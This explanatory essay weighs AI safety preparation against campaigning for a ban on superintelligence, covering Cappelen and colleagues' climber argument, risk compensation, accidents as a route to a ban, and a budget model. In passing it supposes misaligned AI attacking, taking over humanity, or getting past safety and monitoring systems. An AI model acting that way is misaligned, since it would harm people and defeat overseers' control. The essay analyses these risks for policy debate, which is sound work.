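Someone who wants to ban superintelligence might also support emergency plans and stronger defences in case the ban failed. But a government with a plan for a rogue AI might feel safe enough to let companies build one, and the plan might take money and attention from the campaign for a ban. Defences that stopped small accidents might also let development continue until AI could cause a much larger one.

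### The doomed rock climber

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) illustrates the danger of larger accidents with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

They argue that AI safety work may be like the chalk, because it lets companies build more powerful systems before the first serious failure. Their argument has four premises:

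1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

On this argument, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle, since its reasoning seems sound but its conclusion is very implausible, and they consider replies to each premise.

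An optimist would reject the first premise, but safety would then have to improve faster than AI's ability to do harm. Fewer disasters would not be enough, because a longer wait for the next one gives AI more time to become powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, since every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger grew equally on average, danger would sometimes be ahead. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where Luthor needs only a brief advantage to cause a disaster.

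These reasons make a failure likely but not certain. A constant risk of 1% a year would make a failure about 99% likely within 500 years. But if the risk started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of a failure ever happening would be about 19%.

The second premise could be false if people can limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is harder than causing it. Anyone can throw a rock into a pond, but cancelling the ripples would take very precise work, and nobody can bring back the dead. They also worry that such measures could make the timing of failures less predictable, which could raise the average damage. If damage grows with the square of an AI's power, a failure at power 10 does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to happen at 5 or 15 does 125 on average. But they don't explain why a store of vaccines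 or grain would make the timing less predictable.

They don't object to antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread, provided that such measures don't encourage faster AI development. They also concede that if the cliff had handles, the woman might fall from higher up and still be hurt less, because the handles would help her climb but also let her catch herself when she slipped.

A reader in the online discussion *AI safety a climb to armageddon* disputes the third premise, noting that people are already rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. If developers will keep going without safety measures, withholding those measures won't stop AI from becoming more powerful.

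Looking only at the first failure can also be misleading. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They answer that later AI disasters are not certain, as the attacks on the town and city are, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. AI that seemed safe might also attract more investment, which would bring the final disaster sooner.

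Few people would reject the fourth premise. Some philosophers think a person should keep certain promises even when doing so makes things worse, but Cappelen and colleagues call it "a bit desperate" to rely on that view here.

### When a safety measure does more harm than good

The climber example works partly because a fall ends the climb. AI companies might carry on after an accident that killed thousands of people. Let *s* be the chance that a safety measure prevents a final disaster that would otherwise happen, and *b* the chance that, without the measure, an early accident would lead to a lasting halt that prevents it. If the early accident would kill very few people compared with the final disaster, the measure saves lives on average when

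*s* > *b*.

A measure with a 5% chance of preventing extinction is therefore worth having if an early accident would have had a 2% chance of stopping AI development, but not if the accident would have had a 10% chance of doing so. Cappelen and colleagues assume that failure is certain, which in effect sets *s* to zero.

Another reader in the same discussion objects that the main safety measure Yudkowsky and others want is a halt, which would be like telling the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, so the argument counts more against preparation than against prohibition.

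Some kinds of preparation also do much more than others to enable risky development. Developers who trust their confinement and monitoring can run systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. A food reserve doesn't help anyone train a model, although it might still make people less afraid of the result.

### Whether protection makes people take more risk

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because others will bear part of the loss. A related idea, risk compensation, is that people take more risk when they feel safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety standards had achieved nothing overall because drivers of safer cars drove more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says later research proved his results wrong.

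Other studies have found some compensation. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with helmets took more risks on a laboratory test where a helmet offered no protection. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis that found helmets reduced cyclists' injuries and found only limited evidence of any harmful effect. People may therefore take a little more risk and still be safer overall.

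Research on HIV suggests that a protective measure loses more of its benefit if people it doesn't protect also take more risks. Circumcision lowers men's risk of infection, but health workers feared circumcised men would use fewer condoms. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* describes a pooled analysis that found no such change for at least two years, though some other studies found possible signs of one. According to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, models show little loss of benefit if only circumcised men and their partners take more risks, but a substantial loss if the whole adult population does. A government's emergency plan for AI could similarly reassure people it doesn't protect.

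These studies are about people who risk mainly their own health or their partners'. An AI company puts everyone at risk and collects most of the profit itself, so moral hazard could be stronger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that race to develop AI and share the risk of a disaster. The companies keep racing for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If preparation made a disaster seem less likely, it could therefore encourage a race that fear would have prevented.

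Competition may also push companies into taking risks whether or not anyone prepares. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved them ahead faster but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Volunteers who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. A government that wanted companies to be more careful might therefore do better to slow the race than to leave society unprepared.

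The earlier formula shows how much extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit of preparation. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 40% and an emergency response would stop 5% of catastrophes from becoming global. The response would do more harm than good if it reassured people so much that the chance of a catastrophe rose above about 42% (0.4 / 0.95). If the response stopped half of catastrophes from becoming global, the chance would have to rise above 80%. Preparation is therefore most likely to do more harm than good when it is widely trusted but hardly works.

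### Accidents as a route to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, written with Simon Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne return to accidents. They imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody halts AI development. In 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned such research in time.

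In a 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they want people to be ready to win a ban after an accident, not to cause one. They don't conclude that people should let disasters happen, but they suggest that those who hope for such a ban may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over requiring a licence beforehand, because licensing prevents more accidents.

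Accidents have sometimes changed policy. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States, although it injured nobody. But cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about 7 million, and no country has banned cars. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system.

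A near miss might be enough to build support for a ban. The break-ins of 2026 were not catastrophic, yet within months members of Congress had introduced a ban and Amodei had called for slower development. The break-ins may not have caused either, and no ban has passed. But the timing suggests that people can learn from a failure without suffering its worst effects, provided that companies disclose what happened. When a safety system stops an attack, publishing the evidence would help a campaign for a ban more than keeping it quiet.

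### Preparation that helps a ban

A disaster can lead to a ban only if enough people and working institutions survive to agree on one. If a weak misaligned AI attacked too early, vaccines, backup power and a practised shutdown could limit the damage. Investigators would also need to show that AI was responsible, which the players in RAND's exercises could not do until a week into the crisis. Better monitoring would help during the emergency and in the political argument afterwards.

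Preparation could also make a ban easier to accept. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne warn that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to give up. Hospitals and power companies that could still operate without their most advanced AI systems would have less reason to oppose restrictions on them. Some measures would serve both preparation and a ban. If inspectors keep a list of large data centres to enforce a ban, an emergency team can use it to decide what to disconnect.

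Preparation is also insurance in case the ban fails. While it lasted, governments could work on projects that are too slow for the present pace of AI, such as replacing hospital control systems. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), similarly treats international security and domestic adaptation as interdependent. It argues that people can build a society in which they live with AI and keep real influence only if rival powers are stable enough to allow it.

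### What people must prepare for in advance

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the argument that a misaligned superintelligence would leave people powerless and an aligned one would solve their other problems, so alignment is the only problem that needs work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

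Other problems could arrive before a superintelligence is available to help. People could use a less capable AI to seize control of a country, and a later superintelligence might then obey them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI could take power more easily with help from people who already have it. They also list highly destructive weapons and AI takeover itself among the problems that may arrive too early for a superintelligence to help.

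Some opportunities also disappear early. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and new treaties take years to negotiate. The United States and China could agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Once one country had built it, that country would no longer have a reason to share.

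An aligned superintelligence would not remove these problems. It could obey a dictator perfectly, and people would still have to decide matters such as the rights of digital beings. A ban would postpone many of these decisions, but people would face them if it ended. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people would lose little by doing much of the preparation, even if it turned out to be unnecessary, and they compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

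Some of their proposals would help a ban. Computer scientists could refuse as a group to work for companies that crossed agreed limits, but they would lose this influence once AI could do their jobs. Governments could also agree in advance on a warning sign, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

At least one proposal for preparing for superintelligence conflicts directly with prohibition. The proposal is to speed up progress in AI methods now, which could make later progress less sudden because fewer improvements would be left to discover when AI took over the research. MIRI's draft agreement would ban much of that work. Someone who wants both a ban and preparation therefore has to choose which kinds of preparation to support.

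### An example of how to divide effort

Suppose a donor puts the risk of extinction at 40% and can fund a resilience programme or a campaign for a ban, each costing ten units. Let *q* be her credence that no preparation could help, and let *b* now be the chance that the campaign brings about a ban that would not otherwise happen. A ban would halve the risk. The programme would also halve it, but only if preparation can help. The numbers are illustrative.

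The campaign lowers the risk by 0.4 × 0.5 × *b* on average, and the programme lowers it by 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − *q*). Since they cost the same, a unit of effort does more good in the resilience programme when

1 − *q* > *b*.

The table shows which does more good per unit.

| Chance that the campaign achieves a ban | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | Prohibition, 5 times as much | Prohibition, 50 times as much |
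| 10% | Resilience, 5 times as much | Equal | Prohibition, 10 times as much |
| 2% | Resilience, 25 times as much | Resilience, 5 times as much | Prohibition, twice as much |

Someone who is 90% sure that preparation is useless should still put her first money into it if campaigning for a ban would raise the chance of one by less than 10 percentage points. If the preparation programme cost twice as much as the campaign, that threshold would fall to 5 points. The threshold applies to the increase rather than the overall chance of a ban, because campaigning is as useless when a ban would pass anyway as when it cannot pass.

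With a larger budget, she should often fund both. Suppose each additional ten units spent on either project achieves half as much as the previous ten, and resilience removes the same share of the remaining risk whether or not there is a ban. The next table shows the best choices if *q* is 0.9 and she spends in blocks of ten.

| Chance that the first ten units achieve a ban | Smallest budget that should include resilience | Best division of 50 units |
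|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 units | 40 for prohibition, 10 for resilience |
| 20% | 30 units | 30 for prohibition, 20 for resilience |
| 2% | 10 units | 10 for prohibition, 40 for resilience |

If she has 40 units or fewer and thinks the first ten would have a 50% chance of achieving a ban, she should spend nothing on preparation. At a *q* of 0.99, she should spend nothing on preparation until she has 80 units. If she were certain that preparation was useless, she should never fund it for this purpose.

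Side effects could change these answers. At a *q* of 0.9, the first ten units of resilience lower the risk from 40% to 38%. If they also made a ban 5 percentage points more likely, for example by making it easier to do without advanced AI, the risk would fall to about 37%. If they instead made a ban 15 points less likely, the risk would rise to slightly above 40%, and she would do better to keep her money.

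Real budgets are also less flexible than hers. An engineer who secures power grids may have no talent for lobbying, and a health ministry can buy vaccines but can't donate to a political campaign.
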